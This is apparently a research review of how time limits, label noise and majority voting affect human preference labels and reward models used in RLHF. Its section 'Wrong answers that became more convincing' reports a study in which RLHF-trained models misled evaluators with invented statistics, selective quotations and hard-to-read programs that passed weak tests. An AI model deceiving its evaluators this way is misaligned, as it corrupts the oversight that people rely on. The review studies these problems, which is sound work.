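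Xing found clearer differences in attention in an existing dataset of 31,854 simpler judgements, in which 25 people chose which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected some people's log-odds of choosing a bar six times as much as others'. People were also more likely to choose the bar they had looked at longer. For a given difference in angle, each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as one step of difference in angle.

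People may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it, so the looking may not have caused the choice. If looking does influence choice, a viewing limit on text could bias annotators towards the first answer, since those who read in order and run out of time will have spent longer on it. Varying the order of the answers across annotators would cancel out this bias across the group.

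### Evidence that haste adds random errors

The best evidence that hurried judgements can stay unbiased comes from a study of news headlines, *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022). Sultan, Tump and colleagues asked 760 Americans to judge the truth of 32 headlines, half of which were false. About half of the participants had six seconds per headline and lost the bonus for any headline that took them longer. The others had no time limit.

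The deadline lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%, about equally for true and false headlines. It did not clearly change participants' slight lean towards answering "false", and it did not change their tendency to believe headlines that suited their politics. In terms of Xing's model, β fell and η stayed about the same.

Even without a deadline, participants strongly tended to believe headlines they remembered seeing before, and the deadline slightly weakened this tendency. Under the fitted model, a typical participant would call a familiar false headline true about 72% of the time without a deadline and 70% with one. For an unfamiliar false headline, the figure rises from 13% to 18%. The errors added by the deadline were therefore mostly ones that a vote could correct, while errors on familiar headlines were common even without a deadline.

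Headlines are short enough to read in full within six seconds, and the limit was not very tight, since people in a pilot took 6.9 seconds on a typical headline. Sultan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bago, Rand and Pennycook with a different result. Participants first answered within seven seconds while doing a second mental task, then reconsidered without a limit. When they reconsidered, they believed fewer false headlines but no more true ones, so their hurried errors had tended toward believing headlines. The second task may have contributed to this tendency.

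An apparent shared shift can also be a chance result in one sample. In the first study of *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, people made generous choices 37% of the time under strong time pressure and 41% under weak pressure. The difference was statistically significant, but it did not appear in either of two replications.

### How a head start grows under time pressure

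*Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018) offers an explanation for such inconsistent results. Chen and Krajbich asked 102 people to make 200 choices about dividing money with a stranger, some with no time limit and others with a limit of two seconds. Under the limit, generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish.

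In the basic drift-diffusion model, a person chooses when the running total of evidence reaches one of two boundaries. Time pressure moves the boundaries closer together, which should bring everyone's choices closer to a coin toss. Chen and Krajbich fitted a version in which the total starts closer to one boundary, so a generous person starts partway towards the generous option. When time is short, the same head start covers more of the distance, which can push choices further towards the option the person already favoured.

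This could affect preference labels. Suppose 88% of unhurried annotators choose the better of two outputs, and halving the boundaries lowers that to 73%. If every annotator instead starts a quarter of the way to the boundary for the worse output, because it looks more polished, 79% still choose the better one without hurry. Halving the boundaries puts the same starting point halfway to the wrong boundary, and only 46% choose the better output. A majority vote would correct the errors made without hurry, but with the boundaries halved it would tend to pick the worse output.

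If annotators initially lean toward different answers, many of their errors cancel out, as they would in a mix of generous and selfish people. The risk of shared error is greatest when nearly everyone is drawn to the same cue.

Time pressure can increase racial bias based on first names in hiring decisions. In *Unpacking Name-Based Race Discrimination*, Abel and Burger (2023) showed 1,500 Americans pairs of workers' first names and paid them a bonus for choosing the more productive worker. Participants were about 30 percentage points less likely to choose a worker they perceived as Black than one they perceived as white. The researchers gave a randomly selected third of participants only two seconds per choice, which widened the gap by about 25%.

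This experiment comes closest to testing surface cues in preference comparisons, because people chose between two options and were randomly assigned to hurry or not. The time limit widened the gap by almost 70% among white participants who supported affirmative action, but made no difference to Black participants or to white participants who opposed it. Abel and Burger's model suggests that many of the white supporters reacted quickly to the names but overrode that reaction when they had time. Annotators who know that length is a poor guide to quality might likewise resist being swayed by it only when they aren't hurried.

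Advice from an AI system is another cue that pulls everyone who sees it in the same direction. In the pathology experiment of *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants relied more on AI advice under time pressure. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The increase is small, but if the advice is wrong, it moves the whole group towards the same mistake. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports a similar pattern without a time limit. People who took longer were more likely to reject AI advice, whether it was right or wrong, but they may have taken longer because they already doubted it.

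Extra time doesn't remove every source of error. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with enough time were better at judging whether sources were relevant and trustworthy. But in that group, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44% for those without access.

Haste can also bias people towards one answer when the material has no obvious cue. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, 60 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They had no clear lean when they aimed to answer within eight or six seconds, but they leaned towards "same person" with targets of four or two seconds. Among the differences between targets, only the one between four and six seconds was statistically significant. Rahbariasl's hurried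 participants similarly accepted more irrelevant articles as relevant. In both tasks, people in a hurry may notice a general resemblance before they find the detail that rules out a match.

### When most people choose the wrong answer

On a question with two options, random error alone can't push accuracy below 50%. If the majority choosing the wrong answer is too large for chance to explain, something must be drawing people towards it.

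Shorter viewing times can produce such majorities, as they did in the experiment on AI-generated pictures described earlier. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports that judgements about the origin of a text or picture were right 47.8% of the time when made in 34 seconds or less, and 56.4% of the time when made more slowly. This is weaker evidence, because participants set their own pace and 47.8% is only just below half.

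In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried to produce shared errors. They slightly altered photographs so that ten image-recognition models would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. Then 38 people saw the pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each and chose between the two animals.

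People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. The changes might simply have made the pictures harder to see, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested pictures with the same changes applied upside down. These were just as cluttered but caused fewer mistakes. In another test, neither option was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered so that a computer would classify it as a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". More than half the time, they chose the animal the changes were meant to suggest.

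Random error doesn't easily explain this last result, because people who were guessing would have chosen each animal equally often. The effect was clear in the fastest third of answers but not in the slowest third. Elsayed and colleagues report that the changes generally don't fool people who can look for as long as they like, but they did not run a full experiment with longer views and checked some pictures only through a later survey of 13 participants.

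RLHF can make ordinary AI answers fool annotators in a similar way without anyone intending it, because it rewards whatever tends to win people's approval.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could spot a language model's wrong answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

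RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs more often afterward. The table shows how often the evaluators were wrong overall and how often they accepted a wrong output. The two question-answering rows differ in the data used to train the reward model.

| Task | Time allowed | Errors, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
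| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 3 minutes | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 3 minutes | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 10 minutes | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the question-answering task, evaluators accepted roughly two-thirds of the wrong answers after RLHF. Guessing can't explain this, because Wen and colleagues counted people who were unsure as disagreeing with the model. A vote among several evaluators would usually have approved these answers. In the programming task, evaluators accepted slightly less than half of the wrong programs.

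The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. In the question-answering task, they used the full three minutes before and after. The programmers took slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The model's wrong answers became more deceptive after RLHF. Before, its arguments for them often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented statistics and selective quotations were more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the wrong programs now passed more often. Evaluators who read the same argument or run similar tests see the same misleading evidence, so their errors are likely to be shared.

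Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so the rise in errors came from RLHF, not haste. The limit probably contributed to errors too, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an average reader covers about 720 words in three minutes. The correct answers came from people who had read the same passages without a time limit, so the questions were answerable. But those people were not shown a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

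Giving labellers more time during training would not necessarily have prevented the problem. The reward model in the first row of the table was trained on labels from people who had no time limit, and its results still misled evaluators who had three minutes. Once a language model has learned to argue well for wrong answers, a short time limit in the next round of labelling may lead labellers to approve those answers.

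### Length, format and differing tastes

Preference labels often favour longer answers even without a known time limit. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared language models in several languages, human annotators slightly favoured the longer of two answers, and this tendency grew as the difference in length increased, up to about 100 words. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which covers answers to clinical cases, found that preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria.

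Longer answers can also be better, so a preference for length is not always an error. Annotators differ in how much length they want. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair, and found conflicting preferences in more than 30% of the pairs. The level of detail contributed to 38% of the conflicts they examined in one dataset and 44% in the other, and format contributed to 20% and 32%. Mistakes in the answers, such as false claims, contributed to only 14% and 24%.

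These differences limit how far style can mislead a group. If half the annotators prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, their biases largely cancel in a vote. But annotators favour longer answers on average, and voting does not remove that bias.

Annotators who would disagree about style after reading both answers might all rely on the same quick impression when a time limit keeps them from finishing. Their labels would then agree more often, and a buyer might mistake this for an improvement. *JudgmentBench* similarly warns that annotators who agree may have converged on surface cues that have little to do with quality.

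A developer could check for this by comparing pairs where the better answer is longer with pairs where it is shorter. The table shows what to look for under Xing's formula, assuming a true gap of 2 and a time limit that cuts β from 1 to 0.25.

| Pull towards the longer answer | Correct when the better answer is longer, unhurried and hurried | Correct when the better answer is shorter, unhurried and hurried |
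|---|---|---|
| None | 88% and 62% | 88% and 62% |
| 0.5 throughout | 92% and 73% | 82% and 50% |
| 0.5, rising to 1 under the limit | 92% and 82% | 82% and 38% |

Average hurried accuracy is between 60% and 62% in every row, so an overall error rate would not show the difference between rows. In the first row, extra votes would correct the errors on both kinds of pair. In the last row, extra votes would make the label more likely to be right when the better answer is longer, but more likely to be wrong when it is shorter.

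## How much label error can a reward model absorb?

Reward models tolerate random label errors fairly well. Flipping 20% of the labels at random made the models slightly worse at picking good outputs, and flipping 40% made them much worse. Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage. In one experiment, flipping 10% of labels according to length hurt accuracy more than flipping 40% at random.

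In these experiments, researchers usually take an existing dataset, swap the chosen and rejected outputs in some of the pairs, and train on the result. This measures the effect of a known flip rate. None of the experiments used labels from hurried annotators, so they don't show how much a viewing limit would raise the flip rate.

### The algebra of random flips

Suppose a share p of careful annotators prefer output A to output B, and a share ε of the labels then flip at random. A label favours A if it started that way and stayed, or started the other way and flipped. The share of labels favouring A becomes

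(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Flipping labels at a rate of ε multiplies the majority's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε. With a flip rate of 20%, a 60% majority for A becomes a 56% majority. As long as the flip rate is below 50%, the majority stays on the same side and can be identified with enough labels.

Finding the better output can take many labels, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between 50% and the probability that a label favors that output. For a nearly tied pair, randomly flipping each label with probability ε multiplies that number by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

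| Flip rate | A 60% majority becomes | Labels needed for a nearly tied pair | 10,000 labels are worth | Largest reward gap the labels can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 1.6 times as many | 6,400 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 56% | 2.8 times as many | 3,600 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 54% | 6.3 times as many | 1,600 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 52% | 25 times as many | 400 | 0.4 |

The multiplier is larger for clear pairs. If 88% of careful annotators prefer A, a 20% flip rate means you need about five times as many labels, but such a pair needs very few to begin with.

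However good an output is, it can win at most a share 1 − ε of the labels, which explains the last column. Random flips therefore compress wide gaps more than narrow ones. At a 20% flip rate, a gap of 1 looks like 0.6 and a gap of 4 looks like 1.3. Lower decision boundaries in the drift-diffusion model would instead shrink both gaps in the same proportion.

This compression doesn't change the ranking if annotators compare every pair equally often, because each output's total wins then move towards the average by the same factor.

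In the earlier example, a 60-second limit reduced accuracy from 86% to 79%. If the errors were spread evenly across pairs, a developer would need about 1.5 times as many labels to compensate. But the limit reduces accuracy most on close pairs, which would need more than twice as many labels in this example.

### Why accuracy barely moves

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and tested how often, in new comparisons, each model gave the higher score to the output marked as better. They concluded that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong.

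"Unaffected" overstates how well the reward models held up. With 30% of labels flipped, they kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, but guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that drops from 70% correct to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. The 79% figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. If that model had started at 70% correct, it would have ended at about 55%.

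Shen and colleagues also looked at the reward models' confidence. As the flip rate rose, the predicted probability that the better output would win moved towards 50%, as expected from the algebra. Accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, so it doesn't reflect this change until the two scores cross.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured the shrinking scores directly by training two reward models on HH-RLHF with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped at random. The models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with 2 billion. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at a 10% flip rate, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%, and it fell to chance only at 50%.

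The average reward margin, meaning the chosen output's score minus the rejected output's, fell much faster. Wu estimates that it halved at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma-2. According to the algebra, it should halve at 25% for narrow gaps and about 20% for a gap of 2, so random flips would cause most of this shrinkage in any reward model. A smaller margin does little harm by itself, because a developer can rescale the scores.

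Rescaling can't undo changes in the ranking. With 10% of the training labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. Accuracy hardly changed because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% went from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably happen between any two training runs.

The correlation between an output's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at a 30% flip rate. At 50%, the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, reached 0.39. Labels are random at that flip rate, so the preference for length must have come from the starting model or the training process. Such tendencies influence the ranking more when labels carry less information about quality.

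### What random errors do to the final outputs

Developers care about the outputs that a reward model helps to produce. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how preference noise affects the outputs of language models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model, but its loss has the same Bradley-Terry form as a reward model's loss.

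The language model had 770 million parameters and was trained to summarise Reddit posts or continue conversations. A much larger "gold" reward model supplied the correct labels and scored the results. Gao and colleagues corrupted the labels in three ways: flipping some at random, drawing choices from a Bradley-Terry model with extra randomness, and adding random errors to the outputs' scores before comparing them. The second and third methods put more of the errors on pairs with similar scores.

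At the same overall flip rate, all three did about the same harm. Below a flip rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of error lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting version by less than ten points. Above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong.

The second method closely matches the drift-diffusion model's prediction about haste. Doubling the method's temperature has the same effect on choices as halving an annotator's decision boundaries. In both tasks, doubling the temperature raised the flip rate from 20% to about 30%, which is within the range where the loss was modest.

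*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models more directly. A language model wrote 20 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. GPT-5 then compared that pick with the language model's default response. The table shows how often the pick won when the reward model had ordinary training.

| Language model and task | Original labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
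|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, conversations | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, conversations | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered performance by two to eight percentage points, and flipping 40% lowered it by 10 to 20. The weakest reward model had the largest drop. With 40% of the labels flipped, the responses it picked lost to the default response more often than they beat it.

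Wu ran a similar test with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The benefit of picking shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%, when the labels contained no information. The judge was a reward model trained on the unflipped labels, which favours reward models trained the same way. A developer could miss the problem, because every corrupted reward model scored its picks higher as it had more responses to choose from, even when the picks were no better than random ones.

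### Which wrong labels do the most harm?

Gao and colleagues concluded that the flip rate matters but the type of error does not. Another experiment by Wu suggests that the type does matter. Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest reward margins or those with the largest. Flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while flipping the clearest pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the version trained on uncorrupted labels when the closest pairs were flipped, and 23% when the clearest were.

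In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, any pair could get a wrong label, but when the overall flip rate was below 50%, no pair was more likely to get a wrong label than a right one. Wu instead flipped every label in the chosen group, so those labels were consistently wrong.

A hurried annotator is unlikely to be wrong that consistently about close pairs. In the drift-diffusion model, haste makes those labels less informative, but they are still correct more than half the time. Wu's experiment more closely resembles a shared error that reverses the majority vote on every close pair.

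The result is puzzling even as a test of shared errors. Wu's suggestion that close pairs supply most of what a reward model learns is plausible when the labels are correct, but flipping the labels of clear pairs should do a lot of damage. If a reward model has learned to score one output 4 points above another, a correct label for that pair pushes the scores with a strength of 0.02, while a flipped label pushes them the wrong way with a strength of 0.98.

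Earlier results from the same dataset are also hard to reconcile with it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their margins for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of pairs, meaning the models on average scored the output the annotator had rejected above the one the annotator had chosen. A new reward model trained only on the lowest-margin pairs did worse than guessing, and flipping those labels improved it. A reward model trained on pairs with margins near zero learned almost nothing.

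Wu doesn't specify which model's margins defined the closest pairs. Flipping the labels should have corrected some mistakes if many of those pairs had negative margins, and done little harm if most had margins near zero. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to decide which annotator errors matter most.

The evidence is clearer for errors that depend on a visible feature, such as length. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random label flips with length-dependent ones, using a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and the HH-RLHF data. The table shows how often the model trained with DPO favoured the right response in each pair.

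| Type of flip | None flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Dependent on length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

Flipping only 10% of labels according to length reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing. Accuracy was slightly higher at 20%, so small differences between these figures may be due to chance, but the gap between the rows is large at every flip rate. Random flips contain no rule for a model to learn, but flips based on length do, and a model can learn it from relatively few labels. Gao and colleagues didn't test errors that follow a rule like this.

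Mistakes about the strength of a preference seem to do much less harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used labels on a seven-point scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their training method learns how large a reward gap each grade represents. They moved some or all of the labels up or down by one grade, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it. With every label moved, the average RewardBench score was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels.

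Replacing labels with random grades lowered the score more, to 0.804 when Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of the labels and to 0.757 when they replaced half. A random grade reverses a preference only about three times in seven, so these replacements flipped roughly 11% and 21% of the preferences and added some ties. The drop to 0.804 may be partly chance, since one of the runs with shifted grades scored 0.808, and replacing a quarter of the labels made no difference on a second benchmark.

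If hurried annotators still pick the right output but misjudge how much better it is, a reward model may lose very little. A pilot study should therefore count reversed preferences separately from changes in preference strength.

### The errors already in the data

The "original" labels in these experiments were far from perfect, so the flips came on top of existing mistakes. Two independent sources of random error combine according to

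1 − 2ε(total) = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂)

If 25% of the labels are already wrong, flipping another 20% at random brings the total to 35%, because some of the new flips correct old mistakes. The multipliers in the first table apply whatever the starting error rate, so with the extra 20%, close pairs need 2.8 times as many labels.

Nobody knows the true error rate of HH-RLHF, the dataset in most of these experiments. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time. Wu takes this to mean that 10% to 15% of the labels were wrong. But if both groups erred independently and equally often, each was wrong about 25% of the time.

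Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a program to look for suspicious labels in three human-labelled datasets. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, 48% of SHP and 4% of HelpSteer. A flagged label isn't necessarily wrong, since it may record an unusual taste or a difficult judgement. Still, the range suggests that error rates would differ greatly between projects even before a time limit was imposed.

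Wu also tested whether annotators would notice a wrong label attributed to them. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short AI responses. After four of these comparisons, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to object in 91% of these cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

The swap happened after people had chosen, so this result doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong. In about a third of cases, the justification fitted the response they had originally picked, so some trace of their real judgement remained. In about a fifth, they praised features of the response they had rejected. Asking hurried annotators to confirm their choice on a separate page would probably catch few mistakes, at least if the page showed only one response.

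### Training losses that correct for wrong labels

A developer who knows how often labels flip can adjust the training loss to account for it. The simplest method, label smoothing, treats each label as correct with a probability of, say, 90% instead of 100%. This discourages extreme scores but doesn't recover the rewards that clean labels would have produced.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, go further. With ℓ as the ordinary loss for the recorded label and ℓ′ as the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

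((1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′) / (1 − 2ε)

This equals the loss clean labels would have given, when averaged over random flips. But it can't restore the lost information, because dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies chance variation along with the signal. A developer therefore still needs the extra labels in the first table. The method also requires the flip rate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the developer knows it, and in practice they try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data.

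Another approach builds the flips into the predicted probability:

loss = −log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded label. Christiano and colleagues made the same correction, with a flip rate of 5%, to allow for random answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues derive an equivalent loss and show that it greatly weakens the influence of labels that strongly contradict the reward model. If a label favours an output that the model scores 4 points lower than the other, ordinary training pushes the scores towards the label with a strength of 0.98, compared with 0.05 when ε is set to 20%.

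In their best-of-20 test with 40% of labels flipped, this loss raised the win rates in the earlier table by 3 to 14 percentage points. It also helped when they added no flips, probably because the original data contained mistakes. Label smoothing and a reward-model version of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' correction raised the average win rate by at most two points.

The proofs by Wang, Liu and colleagues assume that fewer than half the labels for any pair are wrong, and that every careful annotator would agree on the better output. Under these assumptions, a developer can set ε too high without changing the preferred order. With ε at 40%, however, the loss treats a genuine 60–40 split of opinion as a unanimous preference with 40% of the labels flipped, and keeps pushing the two scores apart. It could therefore work poorly for close pairs and matters of taste.

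A single flip rate also describes a viewing limit poorly, because a limit should cause more mistakes on long or difficult pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of loss but estimates a separate ε for each pair from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable the text is to a language model, and the current reward margin. If the estimate exceeds 50%, training moves the scores towards the opposite of the recorded label.

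This method could learn that labels for long pairs are unreliable. It has more trouble correcting for a bias towards the longer response, because it measures only the average length and the absolute difference in length, which don't show which response is longer. If annotators share this bias, they make mistakes when the shorter response is better but tend to label correctly when the longer one is. Xu and colleagues' method assigns both cases the same flip probability if the pairs are otherwise alike.

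Pan and colleagues instead leave out labels that conflict with those of similar texts. This could remove isolated slips, but if hurried annotators made the same mistake on all the similar texts, the wrong labels would match and stay in the data. As Xing showed, training alone can't distinguish a bias that annotators share from a real preference.

A correction can make shared errors worse. Once a model has learned to prefer longer answers, correct labels that favour shorter ones look like mistakes, and a loss that gives less weight to surprising labels may discount them. *Learning Where It Matters* tested Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed to resist wrong labels. Dr.DPO did better than ordinary DPO at every rate of random label flips, but when 40% of the labels were flipped according to length, its accuracy was 44.9%, below both ordinary DPO and guessing.

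## How much can a majority vote repair?

How well a majority vote can repair the damage from a time limit depends on how many annotators vote, how accurate each one is, and how often most of them make the same mistake.

### When annotators err independently

Suppose that n annotators judge the same pair, where n is odd, and each independently picks the better output with probability p. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of n. The majority is right whenever k is more than half of n, so

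majority accuracy = the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

If three annotators each label a pair correctly with probability p, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). When p is 70%, all three are right on 34.3% of pairs and exactly two on 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%.

| Accuracy of one annotator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
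|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |

Voting helps most when annotators are already fairly accurate. Taking the majority of nine votes cuts a 20% error rate to 2%, but cuts a 40% error rate only to 27%. If annotators are right less than half the time, extra votes make the majority less accurate. Condorcet described both effects in 1785, in his work on juries.

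Under the drift-diffusion model, a majority vote can nearly reverse the effect of haste. Halving the decision boundaries lowers the share of annotators who choose the better output from 88% to 73%, and taking the majority of five raises accuracy back to 88%. For other pairs, it raises accuracy from 82% to 95% and from 52% to 55%, which also match the figures before the boundaries were halved. This works only if all the extra errors are random, and the buyer pays for five judgements instead of one.

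### When a pair misleads most annotators

Now suppose that most annotators choose the worse output on one pair in five, perhaps because it is more polished and its flaw appears too late in the text for them to reach within the time limit. Only 30% of annotators choose the better output on those pairs, compared with 80% on the rest. The average annotator is still right 70% of the time.

The table compares this case with two others that have the same average accuracy. In one, every pair is equally hard. In the other, half the pairs are easy and half are close to a coin toss, but none misleads the majority.

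| Share of annotators who are right | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every pair | 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% | 98% |
| 85% on half the pairs, 55% on the other half | 70% | 76% | 78% | 81% | 85% |
| 80% on four-fifths of pairs, 30% on one-fifth | 70% | 76% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

In the bottom row, accuracy levels off at 80% no matter how many votes the buyer adds. Accuracy on the misleading pairs falls from 30% with one vote to 10% with nine and 2% with 25, which eventually cancels the gains on the other pairs.

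Annotators' errors are correlated in both of the lower rows. If errors were independent, two annotators would both be wrong on 9% of pairs, but in these rows the figures are 11% and 13%. Correlation slows the gains from voting, but it doesn't always limit them. In the middle row, accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as votes are added, because for every pair, most annotators choose the right answer. With up to nine votes, accuracy is almost the same in the two rows, so a buyer who pays for three or five votes per pair could know the majority's accuracy exactly and still not know whether more votes would help.

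The maximum accuracy of a majority vote is the share of pairs that most annotators judge correctly. If a tighter viewing limit raised the share that most annotators misjudge from 5% to 20%, the maximum would fall from 95% to 80%. A share of 20% is plausible for some material. In the experiment on AI-generated pictures described earlier, the majority of viewers was wrong about 17% of those pictures after a 20-second look and 43% after a one-second look.

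Discarding the pairs on which annotators disagree doesn't solve this. Suppose a buyer collects five votes per pair and keeps only the unanimous pairs. If every pair were equally hard, 1.4% of the remaining labels would be wrong. If one pair in five were misleading, the buyer would discard 70% of the pairs and 11% of the remaining labels would still be wrong, nearly all of them on misleading pairs.

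### Over 99% accuracy on the photographs that remain

Lim and colleagues tested voting under a viewing limit, using the dog photographs described earlier. They worried that hurried people might rely on the same mental shortcuts and so agree on the same wrong breed.

The researchers drew three to six people at random from each group of ten and kept only the photographs on which two-thirds of them agreed on a breed, a method called consensus filtering. They repeated the draw ten times and averaged the results.

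| Viewing time | Photographs kept, 3 voters | Accuracy on those kept, 3 voters | 4 voters | 5 voters | 6 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 161 of 250 | 99.57% | 99.15% | 99.89% | 99.94% |
| 1,000 milliseconds | 212 of 250 | 99.95% | 99.66% | 99.83% | 99.96% |
| 2,500 milliseconds | 203 of 250 | 100.00% | 99.91% | 99.96% | 100.00% |

Accuracy after voting is above 99% in every condition, even when the voters saw each photograph for only 100 milliseconds and were individually right 88% of the time. But much of that improvement came from discarding photographs. With three voters at 100 milliseconds, voting discarded 89 of the 250 photographs, more than a third, and labelled about 160 of the remaining 161 correctly. A single person from the same group would have labelled about 221 of the 250 correctly and 29 incorrectly.

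The filter also seems to have been stricter than a two-thirds rule. If three people are each right 88% of the time and err independently, at least two of them should name the correct breed on about 240 of the 250 photographs, and all three should do so on about 172. The actual figure was 161, which is much closer to what a unanimity rule would give.

Clustered errors can't explain the gap. Three people who make about 29 mistakes each make about 88 in total. Under a two-thirds rule, a photograph drops out only if at least two of the three get it wrong, so at most 44 could have dropped out. The 88% figure treats Cairn and Yorkshire terriers as one breed, and the vote may have counted them separately. Even then, losing 89 photographs would take about 30 extra mistakes per person on only 50 photographs of those terriers, a higher error rate than guessing between the two breeds would give.

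A likely explanation is that the program required more than two-thirds agreement instead of at least two-thirds. Two votes out of three would then fail, while three out of four would pass. This looser rule for four voters would also explain why accuracy dipped from three voters to four at every viewing time. Lim and colleagues have released their code, so someone could check. If the explanation is right, an ordinary majority of three might have labelled nearly 80 more photographs correctly at 100 milliseconds.

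The errors clustered on certain kinds of photograph. At 100 milliseconds, people were right on 83% of photographs that showed puppies, 80% of those that showed more than one dog, and 69% of those that showed small dogs. Even at 69%, a majority vote would usually have found the right breed. With one second, accuracy on these photographs was 95% or higher.

Voters made a few of the same mistakes. With four voters at 100 milliseconds, about one in 120 of the remaining labels was wrong. If mistakes had been independent and spread evenly over the other nine breeds, fewer than one in 10,000 would have been wrong. The most likely cause is confusion between the two terriers.

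Lim and colleagues suggest showing the discarded photographs again with a longer limit, or to more people. This is sensible because disagreement marks the items that need more time. The same approach would work for preference comparisons when hurried annotators disagree, but not when they agree on the wrong answer.

### Ten breeds and two answers

Majority voting works better for labeling dog breeds than it would for preference comparisons. Each breed label has nine possible wrong answers, so people who misidentify a dog may split their votes among different breeds, which makes any one wrong breed less likely to win. When people choose between two outputs, everyone who is wrong votes for the same one.

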